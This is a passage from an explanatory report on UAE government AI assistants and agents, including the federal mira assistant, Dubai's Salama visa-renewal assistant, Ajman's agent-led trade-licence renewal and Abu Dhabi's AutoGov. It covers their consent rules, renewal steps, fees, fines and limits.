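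The most important rule for residents is that an assistant should explain the steps and get the user's consent before taking any action. The published account does not specify how many approvals a request would need. Read literally, the rule could mean asking permission to open a record, again to submit the form and again to pay. This would protect residents from surprises but might feel like clicking through the old screens again. A single approval at the start would be quicker, but residents would be agreeing to a payment before knowing that the data were correct. A reasonable compromise would be one approval for the routine steps and another just before payment.

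The consent rule also limits how proactive mira can be. Bin Taliah said in November that mira would process service requirements proactively. Under the rule, it could prepare a visa renewal in advance but would have to ask the resident before submitting it, unless the resident had given standing permission, meaning consent given once for repeated actions. Abu Dhabi's AutoGov uses standing permission, but federal officials have not announced anything similar for mira.

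The guide calls for a unified and secure payment method. The published account does not cover refunds, for instance when an agent pays for the wrong service.

Mira is meant to be secure and protect users' privacy, but the account also has no details on how long an assistant may keep a conversation or who may read it. People are likely to tell an assistant more than they would put on a form. Someone explaining a late renewal might mention an illness or a dispute with an employer. Officials have not said whether all the systems behind mira will be among the 90% that are to be within secure government infrastructure under the November strategy.

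The guide is more specific about human support. Each service needs a plan for exceptional cases and technical faults, with a smooth transfer to a specialist employee when necessary. The assistant should pass on all the details of the request and the steps already completed, so that the person does not have to explain everything again. This also means that the employee receives whatever the person told the assistant.

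The account does not mention a right to speak to an employee on request. A resident whose application has hit a technical fault should be transferred, but one who doubts the assistant's answer might first have to persuade it to transfer them.

At the end, the user should get a clear result and be able to question it, correct it or object. This goes further than the portal's English summary, which does not mention objections. But an objection feature in an app is different from a legal right of appeal, and the account does not explain who would consider the objection or how soon.

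It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce any of this. The document is a guide for government entities, and neither published summary mentions a penalty for ignoring it.

### Testing and preparation for March

The closest thing to enforcement is a laboratory for agentic government services, which the government launched in October. Ministries and authorities use it to test services with members of the public, observe how people use them and correct problems. Al Bayan reports that the lab also checks that services are ready and offer a good enough experience before approving them for launch or expansion.

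If the lab applies the design guide strictly, it could stop a service that makes payments without asking or gives people no way to reach an employee. But the launch announcement does not specify what a service must do to pass or whether the lab will publish its results. The announcement also gives the lab the job of getting services ready faster, which could conflict with holding them back.

Officials and academics have proposed measures of success that are mostly about convenience. Bin Taliah said the government would judge an assistant by whether it completes the service, not by how many messages it exchanges. Bakhit suggested measuring the time saved, the steps removed and the share of transactions completed at the first attempt. Al Hamouri would add the procedures abolished and people's trust and satisfaction. These measures are useful, but an assistant could do well on most of them and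 still make serious mistakes. For example, if it renewed the wrong family member's visa, that would still count as a completed transaction. Whoever approves services for launch would also need a count of such errors.

In late November the government held a workshop to speed up preparations for mira. Al Bayan reported on 30 November that Al Gergawi attended with senior officials and the teams that run public services. Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) places the workshop at Expo City Dubai, where Sheikh Mohammed had unveiled the assistant a week earlier. Al Gergawi told participants that the government was moving from improving its services to completely redesigning how people experience them.

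The workshop confirmed March 2027 as the start date but did not produce a published list of services or a count of the authorities that are ready. Al Hamouri thought the hardest part would be more institutional and human than technical, because employees have to move from processing transactions to managing the systems that process them. Governments normally prepare staff three months before a launch, but with so little time left, the first version may well handle questions and simple renewals better than requests that need several authorities to act together.

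## Residence visas, Emirates IDs and job changes

Residency and identity documents will be among mira's first services in March 2027, but Dubai already has an AI assistant that renews residence visas. GDRFA Dubai runs the assistant, which works through WhatsApp from 7 December 2026, and expects a simple renewal to take about a minute. Visa renewals are therefore the best test of the forecast that renewals would go from days to minutes.

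Suppose an accountant works for a private company in Dubai and her two-year residence visa expires in three months. Her Emirates ID expires with the visa, so she needs to renew both.

### How a renewal works now

The accountant's sponsor, rather than the accountant herself, applies to renew her visa. For a salaried resident, the sponsor is normally the employer. The UAE Government's *General provisions for the residence visa*, a page on the official portal dated July 2026, makes the sponsor responsible for renewing the visa before it expires. Residents who sponsor a relative, typically a spouse or child, file that relative's renewal themselves.

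Emirates 24|7's *UAE residence visa renewal guide* lists the documents the company needs first: a passport valid for at least six months, a recent photograph, a medical fitness certificate for anyone aged 18 or over, and health insurance from a provider licensed in the UAE. A private-sector employee also needs a work permit from the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE), the federal labour ministry. GDRFA Dubai's *Renewing a residence permit for the private sector* lists only the passport copy, the photograph and the medical examination, perhaps because the authority can already see the permit and the insurance in other systems.

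The accountant has to go to a clinic for the medical test. GDRFA Dubai's *Issuance of a residence permit for gov- semi-gov sector* requires a result no more than three months old. If this rule for government employees also applies to her, she can't take the test long in advance.

The employer then logs in to GDRFA Dubai's website or app, fills in the application and pays. It can also send someone to a GDRFA Dubai office or an Amer centre, a service centre that files immigration applications in Dubai. Applicants must also pass a security check. GDRFA Dubai gives an expected completion time of 48 hours, and an older Gulf News guide, *UAE*, gives the same figure for the ICP's online renewals.

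Dubai residents also deal with the ICP for their Emirates ID. Customers can renew their residency and the card in one electronic form, according to Gulf News' *ICP reminds UAE residents to renew residency Emirates ID on time*. In Ajman Government's *Renew ID card*, the resident applies and pays, the residency is issued, and the card arrives last.

Anyone aged 15 or over must give fingerprints and a signature through an ICP service centre, according to the UAE Government's *Emirates ID*. For renewals, the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah's *Renew Emirates ID* tells residents to visit a preventive medicine centre if the authorities need to take their biometrics again, so those with usable fingerprints on file probably don't need another visit.

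GDRFA Dubai charges 200 UAE dirhams (AED), about $54, for the residence permit, plus two levies of AED 10 each and AED 20 for delivery. It also lists a "fee inside the country" of AED 500 without explaining when it applies. With that fee, the total is AED 740, excluding the Emirates ID fee.

The UAE Cabinet's *Table (1) Attached to Cabinet Resolution No. (88) of 2022* (2022) sets the ICP's fees for a work residence permit at AED 100 for the application plus AED 100 for each year. The Emirates ID costs another AED 100 a year, and each online transaction costs AED 100. Two years of residency and the card therefore cost AED 600 if the ICP treats them as a single transaction, excluding the medical test and insurance.

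### Which steps an AI agent could take over

The table divides the accountant's renewal into steps. GDRFA Dubai has publicly described the approval of simple cases, but the other entries are inferences from the published requirements.

| Step | Could an agent do it from existing records? | Does the resident have to be there? | Does someone else have to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the renewal | It could prepare the form | No | Yes, the employer has to want to keep her |
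| Renew the work permit | Mostly, from the contract and company file | No | MoHRE approves it |
| Take the medical test | Only the booking and the transfer of the result | Yes | Medical staff determine the result |
| Prove health insurance | Yes, if the insurer shares its data | No | No, unless the policy has lapsed and the employer must choose another |
| Supply passport copy and photograph | The passport copy, unless she has a new passport; a recent photograph has to come from her | No, she can upload them | No |
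| Pass the security check | It could search the databases | No | Probably an officer, if a search finds something |
| Pay | Yes, with permission | No | No |
| Approve the residence permit | Yes, in simple cases | No | An officer, probably, in complicated cases |
| Renew the Emirates ID | Yes, once the residency is approved | Only if the ICP needs new fingerprints | Probably not in a routine case |
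| Deliver the card | No | No | No |

Most of the steps involve copying, checking or sending information, which software does well. The main exceptions are the employer's decision and the medical test. An agent could remind the accountant to book the test and attach the result, which would prevent some delays, but the test would still take her part of a day.

The security check is harder to assess because the authorities, understandably, do not publish how they do it. If it only compares a name and passport number with a list, a computer can finish it in seconds, but if an officer looks into every case, it will limit the speed of the whole renewal.

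### Whether a renewal can take minutes

GDRFA Dubai takes 48 hours to process a complete application. RAKEZ's *Visa Renewal* is a better guide to the whole renewal. RAKEZ runs free zones, areas with their own business rules, in Ras Al Khaimah and sells its companies a package that covers the visa, medical test and Emirates ID. The standard package takes four working days and costs AED 3,500. The fast one takes one working day and costs AED 5,964.

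A complete renewal can already be done in one day, for a fee. RAKEZ offers a medical result within an hour, and speeding up the other steps would matter little if that result took much longer. An AI agent might cut the remaining paperwork to minutes, but the accountant would still have to travel to the clinic, take the test and wait for the result.

Varghese's forecast that checks and approvals could happen instantly is therefore plausible for the application itself but misleading for an adult's renewal as a whole. The government could cut the whole renewal to minutes only by dropping the test or accepting an older result. Either change would be a public health decision rather than a software improvement.

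The test applies from the age of 18, so a parent renewing a younger child's visa may need only a passport copy, a photograph and a payment. Children's renewals are the most likely to take minutes from start to finish.

### Salama, Dubai's renewal assistant

GDRFA Dubai introduced its AI assistant, Salama, in 2024, two years before the federal government announced its plan. (The authority is now called the General Directorate of Identity and Foreigners Affairs but has kept the old abbreviation.) Gulf News' *Dubai launches ‘Salama’ AI platform to ease visa services* describes an early demonstration. When a father logged in, Salama identified him, listed the relatives he sponsored and showed how long each could stay. He chose to renew his daughter's permit, and Salama retrieved the necessary information and processed the request. He then paid and received the visa by email.

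The demonstration used the kind of case that suits automation best, because the sponsor was present and the family relationship was already on file. The case was even more suitable if the daughter was under 18, because she would not need a medical test.

WhatsApp is now a second way to reach Salama. The user starts a chat with GDRFA Dubai's official number and proves their identity with UAE Pass. According to Al Bayan's *تجديد الإقامة في دبي عبر «واتساب» خلال 60 ثانية* (2026), the assistant then identifies visas close to expiry and suggests renewing them. *No more service centre visits* (Ata, 2026) lists the other steps: the user picks a person, chooses one or two years, enters contact and address details, uploads a photograph and a passport copy, and completes any remaining requirements.

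Ata reports that Salama runs on LangGraph, a software framework for AI systems that work through many steps. Salama counts as an AI agent because it carries out the transaction itself, but in Ata's account using it is still much like filling in a form. Users follow eight steps, rather than making the single request Varghese imagined, and may have to upload a passport the government has seen before. Al Bayan says the authority asks for the photograph and passport copy only when necessary, so some users may have less to do.

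#### Who can use it

The person in the chat chooses from a list of people they sponsor. The accountant can renew her husband's or son's visa this way if she sponsors them. Her employer sponsors her own visa, so she should not appear on the list.

Despite headlines about Dubai residents renewing visas in a minute, most salaried residents should expect their employers to keep using the existing systems until GDRFA Dubai announces a way for employers to renew staff visas by WhatsApp. None of the December reports describes one. When Salama first appeared, it served individuals, and GDRFA Dubai planned to add services for companies later, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai launches Salama AI platform for quicker easier visa renewals*.

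Daily Imroz's *Dubai visa renewal now just a WhatsApp message away* (2026) relays remarks to Gulf News by Major Darwish Mohammed Al Mansouri, who heads the department that develops GDRFA Dubai's main systems. He expected the WhatsApp renewal service to reach "individual customers" before the end of 2026, although the published steps already seem to be for individuals. He may have meant people who sponsor themselves, such as holders of long-term visas. Anyone unsure can log in and check the list before relying on the service.

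#### How fast it is

Published times for Salama vary. Gulf News reported 10 to 20 seconds per transaction at the demonstration, while Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Launches ‘Salama’ Platform for Residency Renewal and Cancellation* (2025) gave two minutes. The WhatsApp version is designed to complete a full renewal in one minute, according to *Dubai residents can renew visas in one minute via WhatsApp* (Ali, 2026). These figures probably cover different parts of the process. A minute seems short for entering an address and uploading two files, unless the user has everything ready.

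Al Mansouri said the system can approve simple applications automatically within one to five minutes, but cases involving age conditions or complicated family relationships may need extra checks. He was describing the decision as well as the form, which goes beyond anything federal officials have said about mira. His description also matches the arrangement experts expect for mira.

With automatic approval, a language model might only talk to the applicant and collect the documents, while fixed rules check the sponsor, dates and payment. That would be safer because fixed rules give the same answer every time. GDRFA Dubai has not explained how it divides the work between the AI and the rules.

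Al Bayan reports that automation cut the time for a single procedure from 48 hours to 10 seconds, but that "procedure" could be one internal check within a renewal. GDRFA Dubai's page for private-sector renewals still gives a completion time of 48 hours.

The WhatsApp service opens in Arabic and English. Daily Imroz reports that GDRFA Dubai plans to support seven languages eventually, including Chinese, French and Spanish. Gulf News said the original platform offered more than 40, so residents who are more comfortable in another language may do better on the website or app.

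#### How much people use it

GDRFA Dubai has published many figures for its digital services but not the number of visas Salama has renewed. Salama's transactions roughly quadrupled between July 2025 and July 2026 (up 311.4%), but without a starting number, that could mean a rise from 1,000 to 4,000 or from 100,000 to 400,000.

GDRFA Dubai recorded 6,998,414 residence transactions in 2025, according to the open data on its website. If it published Salama's count on the same basis, outsiders could work out what share of Dubai's visa work the AI assistant handles.

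Al Bayan reports 853 million procedures through the authority's electronic links in 2025, and 655 million through its digital links with 30 partners so far in 2026. That is more than 100 for every residence transaction, so most are presumably automatic exchanges between computers, including checks at the airport. For 2025, Dubai Media Office's *General Directorate of Identity and Foreigners Affairs* gives a lower figure of more than 500 million exchanges with government bodies, along with 70 million transactions completed using digital technology and AI. The exchanges help residents because each can replace a document someone would otherwise have to fetch, but they don't show how many visas the system approved.

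GDRFA Dubai also counts 97% of its services as having adopted AI in 2025. Adoption can involve much less than what Salama does. GDRFA Dubai (2024) described using AI to forecast transaction numbers for resource planning and to answer enquiries. A service could therefore count towards the 97% because a chatbot answers questions about it.

Visits to service centres have fallen by 70%, according to Al Bayan, although the figure has no stated starting year. A drop of that size suggests that many people now finish their transactions without going to an office. The authority credits its digital services as a whole.

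### AI at the ICP

Much less is public about the ICP's systems. O'Neill, who manages the software vendor ServiceNow's Gulf business, wrote in *Agentic AI* that the ICP uses AI to process visa applications, residency permits and work authorisations faster and more accurately. He gave no figures and did not describe the systems. His claim is plausible because AI is commonly used to check documents, but he does not say whether the ICP's software ever approves a visa.

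Residents outside Dubai therefore know less about what will change. They can already renew online, and mira should give them a conversational assistant in March. How much faster renewals become depends on whether the ICP approves simple cases automatically, as GDRFA Dubai says it can.

The promise that mira will help complete Emirates ID documentation within 24 hours is more specific. The ICP already has a 24-hour service, but the portal restricts it to citizens and nationals of neighbouring Gulf states. Other foreign residents can use it only to replace a card. If the promise covers residents' renewals, it would be an improvement, although the card itself may not arrive within 24 hours.

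### Fines for late renewal and overstaying

The UAE Cabinet's *Annex to Cabinet Resolution No. (89) of 2022* (2022) sets the fines, and the official portal's 2026 pages still list the same rates for overstaying and late Emirates IDs.

| What went wrong | Fine | When it begins | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident stays after the permitted period | AED 50 a day | When the grace period ends | None listed |
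| The resident renews the Emirates ID late | AED 20 a day | 30 days after expiry | AED 1,000 |
| The resident does not report a change in personal data | AED 20 a day | 30 days after the change | AED 1,000 |
| The company renews its establishment card late | AED 100 a month | 30 days after expiry | AED 1,000 |

The establishment card is the company's own registration with the immigration authority. It is the employer's responsibility.

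The grace period is the time someone may stay after a visa expires or the sponsor cancels it. GDRFA Dubai gives 60 days for private-sector employees. *UAE*, by the immigration law firm Erickson Immigration Group, lists longer periods for some groups, including 180 days for people in the two highest skill categories. An accountant might well qualify for that, but she should confirm it with the authority before relying on it.

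If her visa and card expired on the same day and nobody acted for 90 days, the Emirates ID fine would start after 30 days and reach its AED 1,000 limit 50 days later. With a 60-day grace period on the visa, she would also owe AED 1,500 for 30 days of overstaying. The total would be AED 2,500, rising by AED 50 a day. She could owe money for the card during the second month even though she was still allowed to be in the country.

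Emirates 24|7's *Emirates ID expired in UAE?* warns that holders of an expired card can also lose access to banking, healthcare, telecommunications and government services. For many people, that would be worse than the fine of AED 20 a day.

#### What an early start would prevent

An agent that started the renewal on time would prevent fines caused by forgetting, but reminders alone could prevent many of them. According to Daily Imroz, GDRFA Dubai will alert visa holders six months, three months, two months, one month and one week before expiry. The accountant can't file the application herself, but she could forward the alert to her employer.

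The resolution penalises a failure to "initiate renewal" of an Emirates ID, so applying within the 30 days should be enough, even if the card arrives later. The overstaying fine depends on when the permitted stay ends. Nothing in the resolution stops that fine while an application is pending, so a renewal that stalls for months could still cost the resident money.

RAK Government's page on the Emirates ID says the authorities deactivate an application that has waited more than 15 working days for payment or missing information. If an agent filed the renewal but couldn't get the medical result, the accountant might think her renewal was still in progress after the application had been deactivated. She would need a clear warning that the agent was waiting for her.

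A resident can renew an Emirates ID up to six months before it expires, but according to the federal portal, renewing the visa one to six months early for travel needs special permission from the ICP. An agent would have to time the visa application around this rule, and the medical test too if the three-month limit applies.

Starting early would also not help if the employer did not want to renew, the resident failed the medical test or the security check found a problem. Nayeem (2026), in *Avoid late Emirates ID renewal fines in the UAE*, reports that the ICP may waive the late fee in cases such as a medical emergency or travel abroad. An agent could gather the evidence for a waiver request, but someone has to judge whether the reason is good enough.

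Prefilled forms carry a smaller risk. The 2022 resolution sets a fine of AED 3,000 for customers who provide incorrect data. It does not mention software that fills in the form, so a resident who approves a wrong passport number without reading it could still be fined.

### Changing jobs

Varghese also forecasts job changes without separate applications. A job change is much harder to process than a renewal because it involves two companies, a labour ministry and an immigration authority. The accountant's job change would normally go as follows.

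1. Her old employer asks MoHRE to cancel her employment contract and work permit. She signs the application, and a letter confirming that she has received all her wages and end-of-service benefits.
2. The old employer applies to the immigration authority to cancel her visa. The Emirates ID lapses automatically, without an application of its own.
3. The grace period begins. Her new employer applies for a work permit and then for a residence visa.
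4. She takes a medical test, and the ICP issues a new Emirates ID.

In Gulf News' *UAE visa grace period*, the lawyer Sunil Ambalavelil advises employees to check with their old employer that the cancellation has gone through. In Dubai, the new residence permit then takes 48 hours and costs the same as a renewal, according to GDRFA Dubai's *Issuing residence permits for the private sector*.

Changing jobs is more complicated for people who sponsor relatives. According to the official portal, they must cancel their relatives' visas before their own. A parent who sponsors a spouse and two children could therefore have four visas to deal with, all depending on the parent's new one. An AI agent that tracked the order and deadlines would be more useful in these cases than in a routine renewal.

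#### What the Work Bundle already does

The federal government began combining these applications before it had a plan for agentic AI. The ICP worked with MoHRE to build the Work Bundle, a shared system for employers. The ICP (2024) manual describes it as one platform for recruiting and managing foreign employees, where the company enters its data once and makes a single payment.

When the government launched the bundle in Dubai in March 2024, it said the work and residence procedures would take five steps instead of 15, five documents instead of 16 and five working days instead of 30. These were targets, so they are weaker evidence than a measured average. Even so, they suggest that most of the saving comes from authorities sharing one form, which doesn't require an AI agent, and that an agent would only be reducing the remaining five days.

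Al Bayan reports that Dubai's version, the Work in Dubai bundle, handled 1,226,086 transactions in 2026. A separate bundle for domestic workers handled 13,687 and removed the need for 25,676 documents, or nearly two per transaction. GDRFA Dubai did not publish a document figure for the larger bundle, but a similar rate would have eliminated more than two million.

The bundle combines the applications for the employer, but unlike in Varghese's forecast, the new employer still has to start the process and the old one has to end the previous employment.

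#### AI in work permits

An agent could link the two halves of a job change only if it could connect to MoHRE's systems. In MoHRE's *Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Labour Market Operations and Services in the UAE* (2025), Shayma Al Awadhi, a senior official at the ministry, describes AI-enabled platforms that share data with other government entities, and models that predict which workers the economy will need. The data sharing should help with job changes, because the immigration authority could see a new work permit as soon as it is issued, but predicting demand for workers will not speed up an individual permit.

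Al Awadhi gives no processing times and does not mention software that approves permits. If mira starts helping with work permits as planned, employers will notice first.

#### What the employer controls

The employer decides whether to offer the job, whether to renew the visa and when to file. It also normally has to cancel the old visa because, according to the portal, residents on a sponsored visa cannot cancel it themselves. An assistant that acts only for the resident cannot do any of this.

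For a job change to work as a single request, the old employer, the new employer and the resident would all have to agree, probably each through their own account. An agent could then file the cancellation and the new permit application in the right order, reuse the resident's photograph and fingerprints, and warn the resident about the medical test. This seems technically feasible with the authorities' existing links, but no official has announced it.

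The resident's signature should stay a separate step. When the accountant signs the letter about wages and benefits, she confirms that the company has paid what it owes her, so an agent that signed automatically could give up money she is still owed. She should check the final payment before signing, then get the cancellation date in writing, because her grace period starts from that date.

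## Trade licences and Ajman's first renewal by an AI agent

Residents who run a business have to renew their trade licence as well as their visa. On 23 July 2026 the emirate of Ajman announced that it had used an AI agent to renew a trade licence, and said no government in the UAE had done this before. The newspapers had forecast this kind of transaction in April, and Ajman's case shows how much of a renewal the agent does and how much the owner still has to do.

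### What a trade licence covers and who issues it

A business needs a trade licence before opening. Each licence covers one or more specific economic activities, according to the Ajman Department of Economic Development's *Commercial Licenses Issuance Service*. Tabrez explains in *Looking to set up a company* that each emirate has an economic department that issues these licences. Free zones license the companies inside them.

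Very small businesses need a licence too. Ras Al Khaimah, for example, fines people AED 3,000 for selling through Instagram without one (Ras Al Khaimah Executive Council, *Executive Council Resolution No. (1) of 2026*, 2026).

Most licensing work is renewals. Sharjah renewed 33,572 licences and issued 4,597 new ones in the first half of 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *38.16 ألف رخصة أعمال جديدة ومجدَّدة بالشارقة في النصف الأول* (2026). Renewals were 88% of the total, which makes them the obvious place to start automating.

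Suppose a resident owns a tailor's shop in Ajman. To renew its licence in the usual way, she logs in with UAE Pass, attaches a valid lease and any approvals her activity needs from other authorities, and pays. The Government of Ajman's *Renew Trade License* lists a service time of 15 minutes and fees of AED 2,810, plus AED 1,000 to 5,000 for the chamber of commerce. The new licence lasts one to three years.

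The lease takes longer. Ajman accepts only an attested lease, which is one certified by the municipality. Attestation takes a day and costs 5% of the annual rent, with a minimum of AED 500, according to the Government of Ajman's *Authentication of Lease Contract for Commercial Purposes*. The tenant must also approve the request with her digital identity. If the tailor pays AED 40,000 a year in rent, attestation costs her AED 2,000. A cleaning fee adds at least AED 600, so renewing both documents would cost her at least AED 6,410, or about $1,750.

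### What happens when a licence lapses

An expired lease can delay a licence renewal and lead to late fees. In Ajman, the owner has one month after the licence expires to renew it. After that, the emirate charges for each month of delay, counting part of a month as a whole one, according to the Ajman Department of Economic Development's *Commercial License Renewal Service*. The page does not give the monthly amount.

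Other licensing authorities publish their late renewal penalties. DMCC, a large free zone in Dubai, lists its rates in *Revised Late Renewal Penalty Fee FAQs*. HiDubai Focus, a business website rather than an official source, gives figures for Dubai businesses outside the free zones in *License renewal avoiding fines for Dubai businesses*.

| Where the business is licensed | Penalty for late renewal |
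|---|---|
| Ajman | A monthly charge, starting one month after expiry |
| Ras Al Khaimah | AED 500 for a first violation, AED 1,000 for a second |
| Dubai, outside the free zones (unofficial figures) | From AED 250, plus AED 200 a month |
| DMCC | Nothing for 30 days, then AED 2,500, rising to AED 5,000 after 60 days; DMCC terminates the licence after 90 days |

At DMCC, the penalty keeps rising even after the owner applies for renewal if they are slow to complete a step assigned to them. An AI agent that started the renewal on time would not protect an owner from this if they ignored its messages.

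A lapse can also affect employees, because a company sponsors its staff's visas. RAKEZ's *Violations Code* (2020) sets out penalties for companies in its free zones that let a licence expire and then delay closing down properly. They face a charge of AED 1,500 a month for up to six months, action from the 30th day against the visas they sponsor, and removal from the register after six months.

Late fines can build up until owners have little reason to come forward. Ajman's ruler waived fines from before January 2018 for businesses that renewed their licences by the end of that year, according to Gulf News' *Shaikh Humaid also issued another resolution reducing fees for registering*.

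### How the Ajman renewal works

The Department of Digital Ajman, which builds the emirate's shared government systems, issued a statement through the state news agency. Aletihad published the English version as *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026), and Al Bayan published a fuller Arabic version. Together, the two versions describe the following sequence.

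1. The system notices that a licence is about to expire and notifies the holder.
2. A link in the notice takes the holder to an AI assistant in AjmanOne, the emirate's app for public services.
3. The assistant prepares the renewal and asks for approval.
4. If the renewal depends on a commercial lease that has to be renewed first, the assistant guides the holder through that step with the Municipality and Planning Department.
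5. The licence renewal then continues automatically, and the Department of Economic Development renews the licence.

The fourth step helps the tailor most. At present she could start renewing her licence, discover that her lease has expired, go to another department and then start again. The assistant puts the lease renewal first and returns to the licence when the lease is ready.

The software company UnifyApps describes building what appears to be the same system in *Unifying Government Services into a Proactive, AI-Native Digital Experience* (2026), which has illustrations labelled "Digital Ajman". According to UnifyApps, the software connects the economic department's licence records, the municipality's lease records, UAE Pass and payment systems. Landlords and tenants can also negotiate a lease renewal online, which leaves a record of what each side offered. That could help the tailor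 if her landlord later disputed the rent.

The company says a full licence renewal takes under five minutes, and that it used to take days of processing and in-person visits. It is advertising its own product, and it does not say how many renewals the figure is based on. The comparison is also generous, since Ajman's own pages list 10 or 15 minutes for an ordinary renewal. The days were probably spent getting leases and outside approvals, and five minutes is only plausible for an owner who already has both.

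#### What "headless" means

Ajman calls this a "headless" service. In software, the "head" is the part the user sees, such as a website or an app screen. A headless system keeps the working parts separate from the head, so that several front ends can use them. Digital Ajman likewise says its services can run on present and future digital channels without being rebuilt for each one. The tailor might renew in the app this year and by phone the next, with the same system handling both.

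The Arabic term means "without an interface", which is slightly misleading because the customer still uses the assistant in AjmanOne. "Headless" describes how Ajman built the service. It does not mean that nobody is involved or indicate who makes the decisions.

### How much of it was automatic

Press reports differ on how automated the renewal is. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* says the transaction in a headless service is "fully automated", but then describes a customer who receives a notice and goes through the steps with an assistant. Fast Company Middle East went further, writing of "autonomous execution".

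Ajman's own statement supports a more modest description. In the Arabic version, the customer remains the decision-maker at every main step. In the English version, the system "requests approval" before it coordinates with other departments, and this order suggests that the approval comes from the customer. Fast Company Middle East instead wrote that the AI "secures approvals", which could suggest that it obtains them from officials by itself.

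The tailor no longer has to remember the renewal date, find the right service or work out which department comes first, but she still has to open the link and agree. Nothing in the statement suggests that the agent will renew the licence if she doesn't. Abu Dhabi's AutoGov, by contrast, can act on standing permission.

#### What the customer approved and paid

The statement does not list the approvals the first customer gave. Judging by Ajman's ordinary rules, they would have included the renewal itself and, if the lease had expired, the new lease.

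The statement does not mention payment either. The ordinary fees presumably applied, since Ajman did not announce a discount or waiver. UnifyApps' account includes payment systems, which suggests that customers can pay during the conversation. It would be reassuring to know that the assistant shows the full amount before asking for approval, because the lease can add thousands of dirhams to the bill.

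#### Who could refuse

Ajman has not explained who can refuse a renewal made this way, or whether an employee looked at the first one. Under the ordinary rules, several parties could stop it:

- the Department of Economic Development, which issues the licence;
- the Municipality and Planning Department, if it does not attest the lease;
- the authority that regulates a high-risk activity, if it withholds its approval;
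- the landlord, who may not want to renew the lease;
- the customer, who may want to close the business.

The department's published conditions for renewal amount to the lease, any outside approvals and the fee, and software can check all three. An agent could probably renew the licence of a low-risk shop with a valid lease without an official making any real decision. Digital Ajman mentions human oversight "where required", but it has not published which cases require it.

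### Renewals before AI agents

Automatic licence renewal is older than agentic AI. EC MEA, a technology news site, reported on an earlier Ajman service called "Automatic Renewal of Trade License". The department texted the owner a payment link and emailed the new licence after the owner paid. The department based the service on how risky each activity was.

Dubai did the same on a large scale. Owners texted their licence number to 6969 and paid through a link. The service handled 68% of the 49,997 renewals in the first four months of 2020, according to Al Bawaba's *33,874 Licences Renewed Through ‘Auto Renewal’ Service, Says Dubai Economy* (2020). It renewed 6,464 licences in January 2021, and the process had been cut from four visits and seven steps to a single text message, according to Dubai Media Office's *6,464 licences auto renewed in January 2021, says Dubai Economy*.

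Dubai made renewal by text message possible largely by cutting requirements. As part of an economic stimulus package, it let businesses renew without a lease contract, and only six activities, such as taxis, car rental and tours, needed another authority's approval.

Ajman still requires a lease, but an agent now helps the owner meet that requirement. This is a harder problem, and helping with it is the July service's main addition to the older text-message service. Owners whose leases are still valid would notice little difference between the two.

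### How many renewals the agent has handled

Ajman has not published a figure for renewals by the AI agent after the first. The July statement left out the business's name, its activity and whether its lease needed renewing, so the first renewal may have been very simple. A month later, Fast Company Middle East still mentioned only that renewal. The Department of Economic Development's page shows 10,247 users of its renewal service, but the counter has no dates and does not separate users of the agent from users of other channels.

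Ajman has extended the technology to other services. Emarat Al Youm reported that the emirate's chamber of commerce launched an AI agent in October for certificates of origin, which show where exported goods were made.

On 7 December Ajman launched Amna, an assistant that will submit service requests on customers' behalf. Al Bayan reported that it would appear in the chat section of AjmanOne within days and handle phone conversations later. It starts with 14 services from the Municipality and Planning Department. The announcement does not list them or explain how Amna relates to the licence assistant, so the tailor can't yet tell whether she will be able to renew her lease and licence in the same conversation.

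Until Ajman publishes more, owners should keep their own record of both expiry dates rather than rely on the notice. The lease date matters more, because an expired lease can block the licence renewal.

### Why a first licence is harder

Varghese forecast in April that registering a business could take minutes instead of days. The first phase of Ajman's July service covers only renewals, so it does not test this forecast. But some authorities were already offering new licences in minutes well before the federal plan.

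In September 2024, Sharjah introduced a licence issued entirely by AI in less than five minutes, according to Asian Lite's *Sharjah unveils world’s first AI-powered trade licence* (2024). At first it was available only through one investor centre and one free zone. UAE Government's *Steps to start a business on the mainland* describes an instant licence in Abu Dhabi and Bashr, an online platform linked to federal and emirate authorities that sets up a business in 15 minutes. More recently, the free zone Innovation City began using AI agents that work within set permissions to register companies, according to a sponsored Gulf News article, *Innovation City launches world’s first AI registration powered by Salesforce’s Agentforce* (2026).

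The forecast was therefore already true for some new businesses when Varghese made it. Making it true for all of them is difficult because a first licence involves decisions that a renewal can reuse. The table compares first licences and renewals in Ajman.

| Requirement | First licence | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Trade name | The owner chooses and reserves one | Already on record |
| Foreign owner | The federal identity authority approves the person | Not listed as a step |
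| High-risk activity | Other authorities approve it | Other authorities' approval, if necessary |
| Premises | The owner finds them and the municipality attests the lease | The lease must still be valid |
| Memorandum of association (the partners' founding agreement) | Companies need one | Not listed as a step |

When the tailor renews her licence, the government already has her name, activity and address on record, so the agent mainly has to check that they are still correct. When she first applied, she had to decide what the business would do, whether to have partners and where to rent. An agent can explain the options and fill in the forms for a first application, but it can't look up these answers because they aren't on record yet.

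Approving a foreign owner or a high-risk activity also requires someone to assess a new case. Ajman's economic department says issuing a first licence takes 10 minutes, the same as a renewal. That can only count the time after everything else is ready, because attesting the lease alone takes a day.

Mistakes also cost more at this stage. The licence lists the activities the business may carry on, and the owner can be fined for any others. In Ras Al Khaimah, the fine for adding an unrelated activity without permission is AED 1,000 the first time and AED 3,000 the second. The fine for breaking the rules for instant licences is AED 2,000, then AED 4,000. If an agent turned "I want to sell clothes" into a licence for tailoring only, the owner could get her licence in five minutes and then be fined at the first inspection for selling clothes. She should read the list of activities before she approves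 it.

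## Automatic renewals and payments in Abu Dhabi

The tailor in Ajman has to approve each renewal, but Abu Dhabi also offers to remove that step. On 14 October 2025, six months before the federal plan, the emirate launched AutoGov, a function of its TAMM app that can make renewals and payments with standing permission. AutoGov is closer than any other service in the UAE to the background renewals that experts described to Khaleej Times.

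The Department of Government Enablement (2025), the Abu Dhabi body responsible for TAMM, gave three examples at the launch: renewing licences, paying utility bills and scheduling routine health appointments. Three months earlier its chairman, Al Kuttab (2025), had asked in *How government can continue serving Abu Dhabi's growing, savvy population effectively* why governments still expect people to remember when their driving licence expires. He pointed out that phones offer help when storage runs low, cars remind owners about maintenance and banking apps flag unusual spending. Unlike these products, which only alert people, AutoGov can also spend its users' money.

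### Answering, reminding, preparing and paying

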